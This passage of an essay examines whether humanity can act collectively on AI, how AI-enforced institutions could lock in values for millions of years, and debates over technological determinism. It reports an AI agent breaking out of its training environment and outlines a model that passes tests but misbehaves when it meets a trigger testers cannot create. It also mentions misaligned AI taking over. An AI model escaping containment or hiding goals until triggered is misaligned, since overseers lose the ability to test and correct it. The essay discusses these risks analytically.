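A group can avoid this problem by giving up one of these requirements. The three blocs could vote only on the reasons and let those votes determine the decision. The project would then stop, even though two of the blocs oppose stopping. Bloc B could prevent this by pretending to believe that the AI was harmless. If the blocs voted only on whether to stop, the project would continue, but they would have no agreed reason for continuing.

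They could also take the questions one at a time and make later answers fit earlier ones. If they vote on the danger and the safeguards first, they have to stop. If they first vote against stopping and then agree that the AI is dangerous, they have to conclude that the safeguards are adequate, although two blocs think they are missing. The outcome then depends on the order of the votes, a small-scale example of path dependence, so whoever sets the agenda could decide it.

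Collective action is still possible. Courts and parliaments face the same problem and still reach decisions, because they have procedures for resolving contradictions and the losing side mostly accepts the results. Humanity has no such procedures or acceptance for decisions about AI, and it wouldn't gain them just because billions of people held sensible opinions.

### A duty to organise

Humanity might be responsible for failing to act even if it isn't an agent. Virginia Held argues in *Can a Random Collection of Individuals Be Morally Responsible?* (1970) that a collection of people can be responsible in this way. She imagines strangers in a subway carriage who watch one passenger attack another, when together they could easily stop him. Held thinks they can be responsible as a collection for not stopping him, because it is obvious that they should.

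In another of her examples, a building collapses on a man, and three passers-by disagree about how to help him. They may not be responsible for failing to take a particular action, because the right one isn't obvious. But they can be responsible for failing to form a group with a way of deciding.

AI is more like the collapsed building, since well-informed people disagree about what to do. Stephanie Collins develops the idea in *Collectives' Duties and Collectivization Duties* (2013), arguing that an unorganised collection of people can't have duties because it can't make decisions, but each member can have a duty to take steps towards forming a group that can. For most people, those steps might be as small as voting for a party that favours an AI treaty, though the head of an AI company could do much more.

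A duty to organise doesn't guarantee success, and three people beside a fallen building can agree on a plan much more easily than eight billion can. But it does leave a gap in Ball's argument, because he treats the absence of a "we" as a fact to accept when it may be something people ought to change. Ball might answer that creating a "we" would mean imposing one group's dream on everybody. That danger is real for a world government with broad powers, but less so for a group that agreed on a few limits and left people to disagree about the rest.

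### Whether a global "we" is already forming

Robin Hanson thinks some of what a world government would do already happens without one. He used to believe only world governments could direct global change, and he worried they would decay and escape accountability. In *Can Humanity Choose Its Future?*, he argues that policies around the world now converge because the elites who set them share a single culture and talk to one another. For instance, nearly every country bans the sale of kidneys, although no world authority requires it.

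Convergence can happen without steering, though. Governments that copy one another may all adopt a policy that none of them has compared with the alternatives. A shared culture also has no procedure for dealing with contradictions like the one between the three blocs, and no authority to make anyone act. It may still make formal agreements easier to reach, because officials who see a problem the same way have less to argue about.

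Hanson expects this shared culture to decay and other cultures to eventually replace it. He calls cultural evolution humanity's superpower so far, and thinks it works only while sufficiently different cultures compete. He sees little hope that the shared culture's elites will decide together to split into competing groups. A world government might one day rule over many different cultures, but without a common culture it would find it harder to negotiate policies and remain legitimate. On this view, humanity's civilisation becomes less likely to last as humanity gets better at deciding together.

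This is a prediction, and Hanson doesn't estimate how fast the decay would happen. It is also a weaker objection to narrow agreements than to a uniform global culture. Countries could all accept a limit on how developers train AI and still differ in religion, family life and forms of government.

Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that humanity isn't a very coordinated agent today, but he thinks civilisation is becoming more able to act intentionally. A civilisation that acted intentionally could choose which technologies to develop. He objects to technological determinism, the view that technology follows a course human choices can barely alter, because it doesn't allow for this growing ability. He describes a race between people who build tools for coordination and people who build AI that makes human labour worthless.

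The trend is plausible over long periods. Ten thousand years ago, no government could direct millions of people, and today two states each govern more than a billion. But the growth of states doesn't show that the remaining step, from about two hundred governments to one "we", is close or even possible. Kulveit's own work also suggests that if states and companies became better at pursuing goals just as they stopped needing people, civilisation might act more intentionally while human intentions counted for less.

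### Who "humanity" leaves out

Saying that "humanity" does something can hide which people are doing it. Andreas Malm and Alf Hornborg made this objection about climate change in *The geology of mankind?* (2014), when researchers had begun to call the present the Anthropocene, an age in which humanity transforms the planet. They argue that a small group of British factory owners introduced steam power without consulting the rest of humanity. They add that, early this century, the richest 7% of people produced half of all carbon dioxide emissions, while the poorest 45% produced 7%.

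The historian Dipesh Chakrabarty defended talk of the whole species in 2009, partly on the grounds that the rich would have no lifeboats in a climate crisis. An AI that escaped all control could likewise harm its owners along with everyone else. People can share an interest in avoiding such a danger and still have an unequal say in what is done about it.

The same argument has now come up about AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress in AI capabilities. He is the chief executive of Anthropic, one of the companies responsible for that progress. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) thinks that Amodei is sincere but that his proposals all benefit Anthropic and would change if they hindered the company.

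Amodei wants AI companies to admit independent evaluators, whom he compares to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Karpf answers that banks have these supervisors only because the government requires them. Without such a requirement, he expects the evaluators to resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse. He adds that evaluators who earn a fifth of what the staff around them earn will eventually apply for jobs at the company.

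Anthropic has since let in staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. According to the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it can't veto their reports, although it can require narrow redactions. This partly answers the objection, but the evaluators still need Anthropic's permission to be there. Karpf, who doesn't think anything about AI is inevitable, objects that the industry is asking to steer itself when governments could enforce rules on it.

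In 2023, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* called for people everywhere to set the "bounds and defaults" of AI systems democratically, but the company admitted it didn't yet know how to design a mechanism for this. Altman and Brockman now say society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but "society" isn't a specific person or group that could make that decision.

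### Attempts to agree on limits in 2026

A company can already slow down on its own. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI paused training and testing of its strongest models because one of its AI agents had broken out of its closed training environment. OpenAI says the pause had "a real competitive cost", and it wants shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind.

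Amodei's plan accounts for how many others must agree to each step. Anthropic could admit evaluators without anyone else's agreement. Common standards and limits on speed require other companies in democratic countries to join, and Amodei warns that some of this coordination is legally difficult without government support. Limits that also cover authoritarian countries require agreements between governments.

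The legal difficulty appeared within days, when chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The subscribers allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

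The suit doesn't prove that an agreement existed, because executives can praise the same idea without promising one another anything. But it shows how hard it may be for companies to make such an agreement. Competition law is meant to stop rivals from jointly restricting what they sell, and a joint slowdown would do something similar, though for a better reason. The law also protects people outside the agreement. OpenAI's *introducing ai futures* says that no oligopoly should control the economy or the basic architecture of society. A few companies that agreed on how fast AI could advance would be exercising some of that control, even if everyone benefited.

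Altman and Brockman's November proposal gives companies something more definite to agree on. There would be limits on how capable AI could become relative to people, and these limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. Before crossing one, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. Altman and Brockman suggest measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text:

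perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ),

where N is the number of words in the text and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next at position i. (In practice, models predict pieces of words.) A model that always gives the correct word a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would be a minimum score.

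A rule like this could help with the discursive dilemma. Companies would agree in advance how to judge whether a model was too capable and whether its safeguards were adequate, and the decision to wait would follow without another vote. But Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen if one didn't. The companies would also have to resist reopening the decision when they disliked the result.

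Rival AI companies have cooperated to some extent on the measurements. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's perplexity scores. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes him as saying that this gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but that shared safety measures are urgent enough to outweigh the concern. On 4 December, Kaplan (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, responded with Anthropic's scores in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Each company gave away useful information without a contract or a government order. However, this was a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a model, and either company could stop publishing at any time.

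Kaplan wants to prevent AI from improving itself without human oversight and says he is eager to work on shared measures. But he argues that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and that companies could easily game it. A limit based on it would also push them towards more reinforcement learning, which comes after the stage of training that perplexity measures.

*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, 2026) estimates how large this gap might be. Among models with public parameters and the same perplexity, scores on an index of capabilities rose 52% as fast as those of the best public models (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If the same were true of the leading companies, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, a limit on perplexity would still allow about six months' worth of progress every year. Companies might make even more progress if they moved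 effort into methods the limit didn't cover.

Arguments about how to measure capability are a normal part of designing a rule, and companies could combine several measures. But every measure has flaws, so they could also argue indefinitely. A company that wanted to delay could sincerely agree that there should be some limit and still find a reason to reject every specific limit proposed.

Governments could end such arguments by passing a law. So far, the US government has preferred to rely on companies' promises. On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police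 yourselves". The government got the same commitments from six fierce competitors, which the companies might have struggled to arrange on their own. But the commitments concern how companies supervise their own work, and slowing down would be a much bigger sacrifice. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026), the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

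*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation requiring testing and imposing speed limits to prevent AI from completely taking over its own development. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals have had a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Congress has procedures for making collective decisions, which humanity as a whole lacks, and it can bind American companies without their consent, but only if enough members want to.

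Even a strict American law wouldn't bind developers in China. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* (2026) recommends common measurements and incident reporting between countries "for better collective action". Amodei welcomes a step in that direction, the White House's moves in September to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. A hotline could help the two governments work from the same facts, and might keep one of them from mistaking an accident for an attack. It is also fairly easy to accept, because neither side has to give up any capability or let inspectors in.

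Agreement on limits would be much harder, partly because the stronger side wants to stay ahead. Amodei hopes the United States will coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls, and he writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". That "we" excludes China, which would have to be part of any worldwide effort to pace AI. Before accepting a limit, Chinese leaders would need some reason to think it did more than keep them behind.

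## How AI could make early conditions last and later choices count for less

Suppose China and the United States signed a treaty limiting AI. In the past, a treaty lasted only while governments chose to honour it, and the leaders who signed it eventually died or lost office. AI systems built to enforce a treaty wouldn't age, and engineers could copy them exactly. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* argues that institutions run by such systems could pursue almost any set of goals for at least millions of years, and perhaps for trillions. If one did, people born later would live under goals they had no part in choosing.

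The paper's authors assume AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person, but not superintelligence.

### A record that doesn't decay

Writing lets people pass on their values, but it doesn't let them answer new questions after they die. The Bible still influences the world, yet nobody can find out what the people who wrote it would have thought of genetic engineering. A stored mind could answer such questions. It might be a digital copy of a human brain, or an AI that had spent years asking an institution's founders how to handle difficult cases.

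Computers make storage errors too, but engineers can make them extremely rare. The simplest method is to keep several copies, compare them regularly and correct any that disagree with the majority. If each copy of a bit has a 1% chance of going wrong between checks, the majority of three copies is wrong about 0.03% of the time, and the majority of nine is wrong about once in 80 million checks. More efficient error-correcting codes need much less extra storage. Engineers can protect calculations in a similar way, and the extra work per step grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Protecting 10²¹ steps instead of 10¹² would take about 75% more work per step.

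These methods assume that errors happen independently, but a meteor that hit a computer would destroy every copy on it. The institution would therefore keep copies in many places and replace any it lost. Only a worldwide disaster or a deliberate attack could then destroy the record.

### AI systems that follow the record

Nobody yet knows how to reliably give an AI the goals its developers intend. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think lock-in requires only an easier version of this problem. An institution that already dominated the world could ban competing systems, so its own could be slow and expensive, and its engineers could study them for as long as they liked. Small errors might not matter, since an AI enforcing a ban on weapons of mass destruction needn't treat every borderline case as its creators would have. But before any institution can reach that position, companies racing one another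 have to solve the harder version. If they fail, Finnveden and his co-authors think misaligned AI systems would probably end up ruling the world.

An AI that starts with the right goals might not keep them, because what it learns could change its values. The institution could therefore keep unaltered copies of the original AI and run them again to consult on important decisions. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution, instead of leaving the job to the Supreme Court.

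The institution could frequently reset AI systems that do routine work to a tested state. A research AI might need years of experience, but copies with less experience could supervise it and approve each new design. The institution could also have many slightly different systems vote on a decision. This would cancel out random drift, but not a change that affected them all the same way.

A system might still pass every test and misbehave later if it could recognise a situation the testers couldn't create. For example, it might wait until somebody showed it the factors of a number too large for the testers to factorise. The institution could supervise the system closely whenever such a situation arose, or search its internal workings for a hidden goal. Finnveden and his co-authors think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to,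 but they admit that they can't identify every possible source of drift.

The risk returns whenever the institution replaces an AI with a better one. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could guarantee that its AI systems will never help with certain abuses. One suggestion is that each system refuse to help build a successor unless the successor will keep the guarantee too. If, for illustration, each handover had a 99.9% chance of working, the guarantee would have about a 37% chance of surviving a thousand handovers. The scheme also relies on making the AI's goals hard to modify, which would make them harder to correct if people later found that they had chosen them badly.

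### Old values in new situations

Even if an AI judge remembers exactly what a constitution's founders thought, their views may not settle a new case. Suppose the constitution promises one vote per person, and a citizen makes a thousand digital copies of herself. The AI has to decide whether the copies are people, which requires learning a lot about a world the founders never imagined.

Finnveden and his co-authors suggest ways to notice when such learning has changed the judge's values. The institution could tell several copies the same facts in different orders and see whether they reach the same verdict. It could also describe the verdict to a copy that had learned less and see whether it firmly objected. These tests would catch some corruption, but they could also mistake honest learning for corruption. A person from 1700 might firmly reject a fair summary of modern views on religion,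 which wouldn't show that modern people had gone wrong.

An institution that feared change enough could keep its values stable, even if they were incoherent, by refusing to consider troublesome arguments, banning philosophy, or halting technological progress so that fewer new dilemmas arose. But a society that stopped inventing too early might never be able to leave Earth, and would die out when the planet became uninhabitable.

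Whoever writes the summaries for the original judges could change their verdicts by choosing which facts to include, without altering the record. Later agents would therefore keep some influence, though most of it would belong to the AI officials running the institution rather than the people living under it.

### Disasters and rivals

Asteroids and giant volcanic eruptions threaten the whole world mainly because they fill the sky with dust, which blocks sunlight and kills the plants people depend on. AI systems could get through a few dark years on nuclear power or stored energy, and biological diseases could not infect them. In one or two billion years, the ageing Sun will make Earth uninhabitable for complex life, so an institution would have to leave Earth to last longer.

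People are a less predictable threat. Finnveden and his co-authors assume that the institution starts out with uncontested military and economic dominance, and that loyal AI systems do all its essential work. A strike would then do it no serious harm, and its soldiers wouldn't join a coup. If necessary, it could assign an AI to watch each person on Earth. In 2022, renting enough computing for one human-level watcher cost about $10 an hour, or $88,000 a year. The price of computing has fallen at least sixfold per decade, and at that rate, watching one person would cost about $400 a year after thirty years.

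The authors doubt that the institution would need to go nearly that far. It would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival of similar strength, or leaving for unclaimed parts of space. People might be free to criticise it, since words alone couldn't bring it down. The authors are least sure about hacking, because one security flaw might cause worldwide damage if a single institution controlled everything.

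They are most confident that a society could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, partly because it could do so by stagnating completely. They also think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, leaving aside the danger of meeting powerful aliens. Much depends on the assumption that one power dominates. If several powers of similar strength survive, the others could still bring down any one of them, however well it stores its values.

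### Other ways for early choices to last

In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill describes ways early choices could last, some of which don't require one dominant institution. For instance, two countries could build all their police and military AI to enforce a treaty between them, provided they could inspect each other's systems well enough to be sure. A country could also bind itself without a partner. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) consider a country that irrevocably commits to retaliating against any attack with weapons of mass destruction, even if retaliation would hurt the country too. Its later leaders could not choose to hold back.

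Rulers might also stop dying. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself, so that his potential successors would never take power. A longer life alone probably wouldn't keep most rulers in power, though. *AGI and Lock-in* cites an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, which indicates that the average dictator would stay in office only four years longer without ageing. Stalin's copies would protect him far more than a longer life would, because they would replace the colleagues and soldiers who might turn against him.

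People's values can outlast them if they design their successors. Most new minds may be AI systems with preferences that somebody chose, and parents might eventually choose their children's preferences too. A dictator who designed his subjects to admire him wouldn't need to spy on them to keep them loyal. Values could also persist without a dictator if millions of parents each made sure their children shared their morals. The children could have full voting rights and still vote as their parents intended. MacAskill worries that this would end a kind of moral progress that depends on new generations seeing things differently.

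People might even fix their own future beliefs and desires. A zealot could edit his mind so that no evidence could shake his faith. Someone else might choose to obey a religious teacher and to keep wanting to obey. MacAskill expects social pressure to push ordinary people into similar changes, perhaps to prove that they could never adopt a view their community despises. These changes would affect everyone else most if the people who made them also held power for a very long time.

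Concentrated power would remove the pressure to reconsider. A dictator could in principle reflect for centuries and then give up power, but he would never have to justify himself to anyone who disagreed. MacAskill adds that the people most likely to become dictators are more likely than average to be sadistic or psychopathic. Even a world government without a dictator would have no rivals to keep up with. And once a civilisation had discovered nearly everything, new technology would stop disrupting the existing order too.

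If star systems turn out to be much easier to defend than to conquer, the first owners could keep them indefinitely. Most would go to whoever was most powerful when settlement began if they were first come, first served, or to whoever was richest if they were auctioned. People born later would have to inherit a star system, buy one or persuade an owner to give them one. Settlement could begin soon after advanced AI arrives. MacAskill estimates that the Sun produces enough energy in minutes or hours to send small probes at nearly the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way, and to other galaxies as well. But a brief early advantage would last only if attackers never learned to overcome the defences, as they eventually learned to overcome castles.

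Lock-in might also happen without anyone planning it. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) mathematically modelled how norms change over the long run in a society that uses AI often. They highlight a risk of value lock-in when AI systems don't adapt as people's values change. For example, if billions of people asked AI assistants for advice and the assistants kept recommending the norms of 2026, it might be harder for new norms to spread. Younger people would then have less influence over what their society came to value.

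MacAskill expects about a third of the variance in the future's value to disappear this century, mainly because of these mechanisms. Variance measures how widely the possible values are spread around their average. He argues that even a small lead in AI could grow into world dominance, and that during rapid upheaval, leaders would build surveillance and other defences just to stay safe. They would have little reason to give those defences up, especially if they expected to live for a very long time.

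The estimate is consistent with very different predictions. There could be a one-in-three chance that this century settles everything about the future's value and a two-in-three chance that it settles nothing. Alternatively, this century could be certain to narrow the range of possible values, reducing their standard deviation by only about 18%. Later generations would have a one-in-three chance of losing all their influence over how good the future is in the first case, but would be certain to keep most of it in the second. MacAskill doesn't say how his overall estimate divides between cases like these.

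### How low the risk of failure must be

With a small, constant chance r of failing each year, Schwitzgebel's formula for the chance of lasting t years is almost the same as

P(survival) = e^(−rt).

For an even chance of lasting a million years, the yearly risk r must be about 7 in 10 million. For a billion years, it must be a thousand times lower.

Natural disasters alone might be too frequent for an AI institution to last a million years. Finnveden and his co-authors quote Toby Ord's estimate that nature has about a 1-in-10,000 chance per century of causing an existential catastrophe. At that rate, humanity would have about a 37% chance of surviving a million years. An AI institution would have to be hardier than we are, and it would also have to survive hackers, rebels, rivals and its own changes of mind. If it faced seven independent risks of equal size, each would have to be no more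 than about 1 in 10 million per year for the institution to have an even chance of lasting that long.

Nobody could confirm such a low failure rate by watching for failures. An arrangement with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing each year has a 37% chance of surviving its first thousand years, though it would almost certainly fail within a million. An arrangement's founders would have to rely on an argument that they had considered every way it could fail. Finnveden and his co-authors say they can't provide such an argument for drifting values.

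### What a lasting effect is worth

Tarsney's model shows how much the value of acting now depends on r. His example compares two ways to spend $1 million. Public health work, such as handing out vitamin A supplements, produces about 10,000 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), each equal to one year of life in good health. Research on preventing pandemics slightly increases the chance that an intelligent civilisation will exist a thousand years from now, and the benefit then lasts until some event makes the original difference irrelevant.

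If humanity stays on Earth, the research is worth

p × v × ∫ e^(−rt) dt,

where p is the increase in probability, v is the value of civilisation per year, and the integral runs over 500 million years. Unless r is tiny, this comes to about pv/r, so an effect that lasts ten times as long is worth ten times as much. Tarsney sets v at 6 billion QALYs a year. He makes p deliberately low, at 2 in 100 trillion, by supposing that if everyone on Earth worked on nothing else for a thousand years, they would raise the chance of survival by only one percentage point.

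In a second version, people settle space at a tenth of the speed of light, and each star supports 300 million good lives at a time, so civilisation becomes more valuable as it spreads. The table shows the results of both versions for different values of r.

| Yearly rate, r | Time until an even chance that the effect has ended | QALYs if humanity stays on Earth | QALYs if humanity settles space |
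|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 700 years | 0.12 | 3.4 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 7,000 years | 1.2 | 33,000 |
| 7 in 10 million | 1 million years | 170 | 900 billion |
| 1 in 100 million | 69 million years | 12,000 | 4.4 × 10¹⁶ |

An effect with an even chance of lasting a million years is worth far less than the vitamin supplements if humanity stays on Earth, and about 90 million times more if it settles space. According to the Global Priorities Institute's summary, the research does better than public health work when r, the yearly rate of events that would cancel its effect, is below about 0.000000012 on Earth, or 0.000135 with space settlement. The Earth threshold is very sensitive to Tarsney's cautious assumptions. It would rise to about 0.006 if the research raised the chance of survival by one in ten billion and each year of future civilisation was worth a hundred times as much.

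The effect of people's actions can end in two ways. Something may destroy what they achieved, or the same result may eventually have come about without them. For example, if humans went extinct, another species might later rebuild civilisation. Tarsney suspects that the effects of reforming institutions and values fade faster than those of preventing extinction, because later people can undo such reforms, or make them anyway if we fail to.

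AI-enforced institutions would make reforms harder to undo, but that isn't enough to give reforms lasting value, because people might have adopted them later anyway. Suppose a good constitution has a 1-in-a-million chance of failing each year, and that without our efforts, people would have had a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of adopting it. The expected difference our efforts make then shrinks at the sum of these rates, just over 1 in 1,000 per year. It halves about every 700 years, even though the constitution itself may last much longer. A choice has the most lasting effects when the alternative would also have been permanent, as when two rival governments are each about to lock in their own values.

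Nobody knows r, and that uncertainty favours acting now. Suppose there is a 99% chance that r is 1 in 1,000 and a 1% chance that it is 1 in 100 million. On Earth, the expected value of the research is then about 120 QALYs, nearly all of it from the 1% case. That is a thousand times what it would be if r were certain to be 1 in 1,000. If the effect lasted 10,000 years, the probability that r is the lower rate would rise from 1% to more than 99%.

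Tarsney concludes that longtermism survives the wash-out objection for anyone willing to maximise expected value. But on some reasonable views, most of the expected value of longtermist efforts comes from tiny chances of enormous benefits, and he thinks it is reasonable to be wary of relying on these. AI lock-in could make the argument less dependent on such tiny chances. If some institutions are fairly likely to become nearly permanent this century, improvements to them could have more than a tiny chance of lasting.

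### Lock-in escape velocity

A regime could pass the point of no return long before its rulers had the technology to keep it in place for a million years. MacAskill imagines a world government that can very probably stay in power for 10 years. It uses that time to secure the next 20 years, then uses those 20 to secure the next 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

The result depends heavily on failure rates, which MacAskill doesn't give. The table compares a regime with a constant 10% chance of failing each period with one whose risk starts at 10% and halves each period.

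| Periods completed | Years since the start | Chance of survival at 10% per period | Chance of survival if the risk halves each period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 30 | 81% | 86% |
| 5 | 310 | 59% | 82% |
| 10 | 10,230 | 35% | 81% |
| 17 | 1.3 million | 17% | 81% |
| 27 | 1.3 billion | 6% | 81% |

The first regime is certain to fail eventually, but it has a 17% chance of lasting more than a million years. Each period is twice as long as the one before, so a steady 10% risk of failure per period means the yearly risk halves each period. If the yearly risk had stayed at its first-decade level, the regime would have had essentially no chance of lasting that long. The second regime faces nearly all its risk in the first few decades and will probably last indefinitely if it survives them.

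People who want to prevent lock-in therefore have their best chance early, when the regime may still look temporary. Leaders could present each extension as a modest precaution, and sometimes they might be right. But a regime's second decade may not be safer than its first, because it could make new enemies as fast as it deals with old ones.

MacAskill suggests that the US Founders may already have achieved something like this. Their Constitution helped liberal values last for 250 years and gain power. If the United States wins the race to superintelligence, and AI systems then enforce institutions based on those values, the Founders will have steered the long-run future in a direction they would have preferred. They would also have been very lucky, because although they meant their institutions to last, they couldn't have foreseen AI, and the result would still depend on decisions that Americans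 haven't made yet. A modern American who helped write those values into AI-enforced institutions might deserve as much credit as the Founders.

### Whether one power could hold on

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Robin Hanson objects that MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future* confuses two ways for values to stop changing. An immortal power might take over the world and forbid any deviation from its wishes. Or many agents might compete in a stable world until the values best suited to competition became the most common. The founders' choices determine the result if a power takes over, but early choices hardly matter under competition, because the same values would tend to win whoever started with an advantage.

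MacAskill's 2025 essay is clearer about this because it discusses concentrated power separately from rivals who can't conquer one another. Hanson also objects that immortality doesn't keep values stable. Cities and nations can last indefinitely, but their values often change a great deal, and people change their minds within a single lifetime. Software also stops working properly, even though it doesn't age.

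Institutions that could restart from stored copies could correct some of this drift, whereas no one can bring back a city's founders to ask whether it has drifted. Stored copies would help less with changes in an institution's surroundings. A program can stop working even if no one has changed its code, because the systems around it have changed, and a preserved constitution could fail in the same way.

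Hanson also doubts that any one power could get far enough ahead to take over. He thinks a permanent takeover is even remotely plausible only if a single AI quickly becomes more capable than all of humanity, and he has long been sceptical of that scenario.

Holden Karnofsky has argued that this century could be the most important ever, partly because AI might lead to societies that stay the same for billions of years. In *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in*, he describes his doubts about that argument. He still thinks technology could remove many causes of change, such as death, shortages and governments' limited ability to monitor their own societies. But a government with complete control at home could still face attack from abroad, and he sees no strong reason to expect technology to end that threat.

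War and rivalry might nevertheless stop. Karnofsky suggests that a lead of a few months could give the first country to automate research the equivalent of several centuries of progress. Rival powers might also divide the galaxy between them, or find that settlements in space were easy to defend. If none of this happened, competition might favour the most aggressive and hardworking minds so strongly that the outcome would be predictable anyway. Otherwise, the world would stay open and keep changing unpredictably.

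Karnofsky argues that this century would be important even then, because people would have chosen an open world when they could have chosen one of the others. If lock-in turned out to be impossible, people alive now would still have the last chance to shape the transition from a world run by humans to one run by something very different. That claim is weaker than his original one, because people would have influenced the start of the new world, but their influence might fade like any other.

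A world would also have difficulty staying open. Karnofsky points out that an open society can choose to lock itself in at any time, and may then never reopen. If an open society had a 1% chance per century of locking itself in, its chance of staying open for 100,000 years would be about 1 in 23,000. The chance of lock-in per century could fall over time, but probably only if people did something to reduce it.

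### Commitments that people can take back

People may need to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values, which MacAskill calls the lock-in paradox. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest designing institutions that can be changed only through a few approved processes, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. For example, automated police could protect elections and enforce whatever the voters decided, so that people born centuries later could still change the law.

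The voters would also have to be independent of the people whose decisions they were reviewing. A government that could design new citizens, or make a million loyal copies of an AI that can vote, could win every election without fraud. An institution meant to let people change earlier decisions would need rules about who can create voters, and those rules would be among the hardest to change safely.

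Other commitments could expire unless renewed. Suppose both sides must renew a treaty every 20 years to keep it in force, and there is a 95% chance they do so each time. The treaty would have about an 8% chance of lasting a thousand years. It would probably end within a few centuries, whether it was good or bad. So a ban on weapons that could destroy civilisation might need to be permanent, since a single lapse could be enough to cause disaster, whereas rules about how society should be organised could expire.

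Temporary measures would at least give people time to think. Ord and MacAskill have proposed a long reflection, in which humanity first makes itself safe and then spends perhaps centuries debating what to do with the universe. Hanson replies that any power strong enough to hold back competition for that long could also lock in its own values. He expects values to converge much more slowly under competition than under regulators. He is right that the reflection would need safeguards against whoever enforces it. Short terms of office and AI systems that refuse to extend them might help, but somebody would still have to build those systems correctly.

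Some choices can't be made temporary. If star systems are easy to defend, nobody could enforce a rule that returned them to common ownership after 10,000 years. Governments that wanted to let later generations decide how to divide the star systems would have to delay settlement, because nothing they sent later would be likely to catch a probe that had left at nearly the speed of light.

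## What history shows about steering technology and making choices last

Delaying space settlement or limiting AI would mean turning down something that powerful people might badly want. History offers some evidence about whether societies can refuse or redirect an attractive technology, and about whether the results of early choices last. A society could easily succeed at the first without achieving the second, since a ban might work perfectly for thirty years but have no remaining effect after three hundred.

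### The case that technology follows a fixed course

Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate all human work, has published a blunt defence of technological determinism. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) compares humanity to a stream that will reach the valley floor despite any barriers people put in its way. It argues that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone chooses, because each invention depends on earlier ones and people have strong economic reasons to use what works. On this view, full automation is inevitable, and the only choice is whether to speed it up.

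Part of their evidence is that inventors often make the same discovery at about the same time. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the process that still produces the world's aluminium. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray each filed papers describing a telephone. The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2010) made a similar argument from such cases. If such cases show that discoveries are inevitable, then replaying history should produce very similar inventions in a very similar order.

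These coincidences do show that individual inventors are often replaceable. Without Bell, the world would still have had telephones. But the coincidences are much weaker evidence about whether whole societies would develop the same technologies if the last thousand years were replayed, because Hall and Héroult had learned the same chemistry and lived in economies with demand for cheap metal.

The Americas come closer to such a replay, since their people had developed separately from Europeans for more than 10,000 years. When Hernán Cortés arrived in 1519, the Aztecs had irrigated fields, cities laid out in grids, a hereditary nobility and tax collectors, much as the Spanish did. Barnett and colleagues conclude that a problem often has only one efficient solution. They compare this to evolution, in which vertebrates and octopuses separately developed camera-like eyes.

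Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, replies that the Aztecs also knew about the wheel and put it on toys, but never used it for transport. Historians often blame a shortage of suitable animals. Drago doubts this because people can push carts themselves, and the Incas had llamas but used them to carry cargo on their backs. Greeks built a geared machine in the second century BC for tracking the heavens, and nobody made anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century AD. Chinese printers had movable type about four hundred years before Gutenberg, but they had to cast thousands of characters, so it changed China much less than it later changed Europe.

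A determinist can reply that carts, gears and cheap printing eventually reached everyone. Drago objects that this makes the theory unfalsifiable, because a missing technology can always turn up later. The reply also leaves out how technologies spread. Mexico got carts because Spain conquered it. Spanish ships, steel and horses helped decide who ruled Mexico, even though the Aztecs might eventually have had all three. Even if the same machines get built whatever people choose, it may matter a great deal who has them first and what they do with them.

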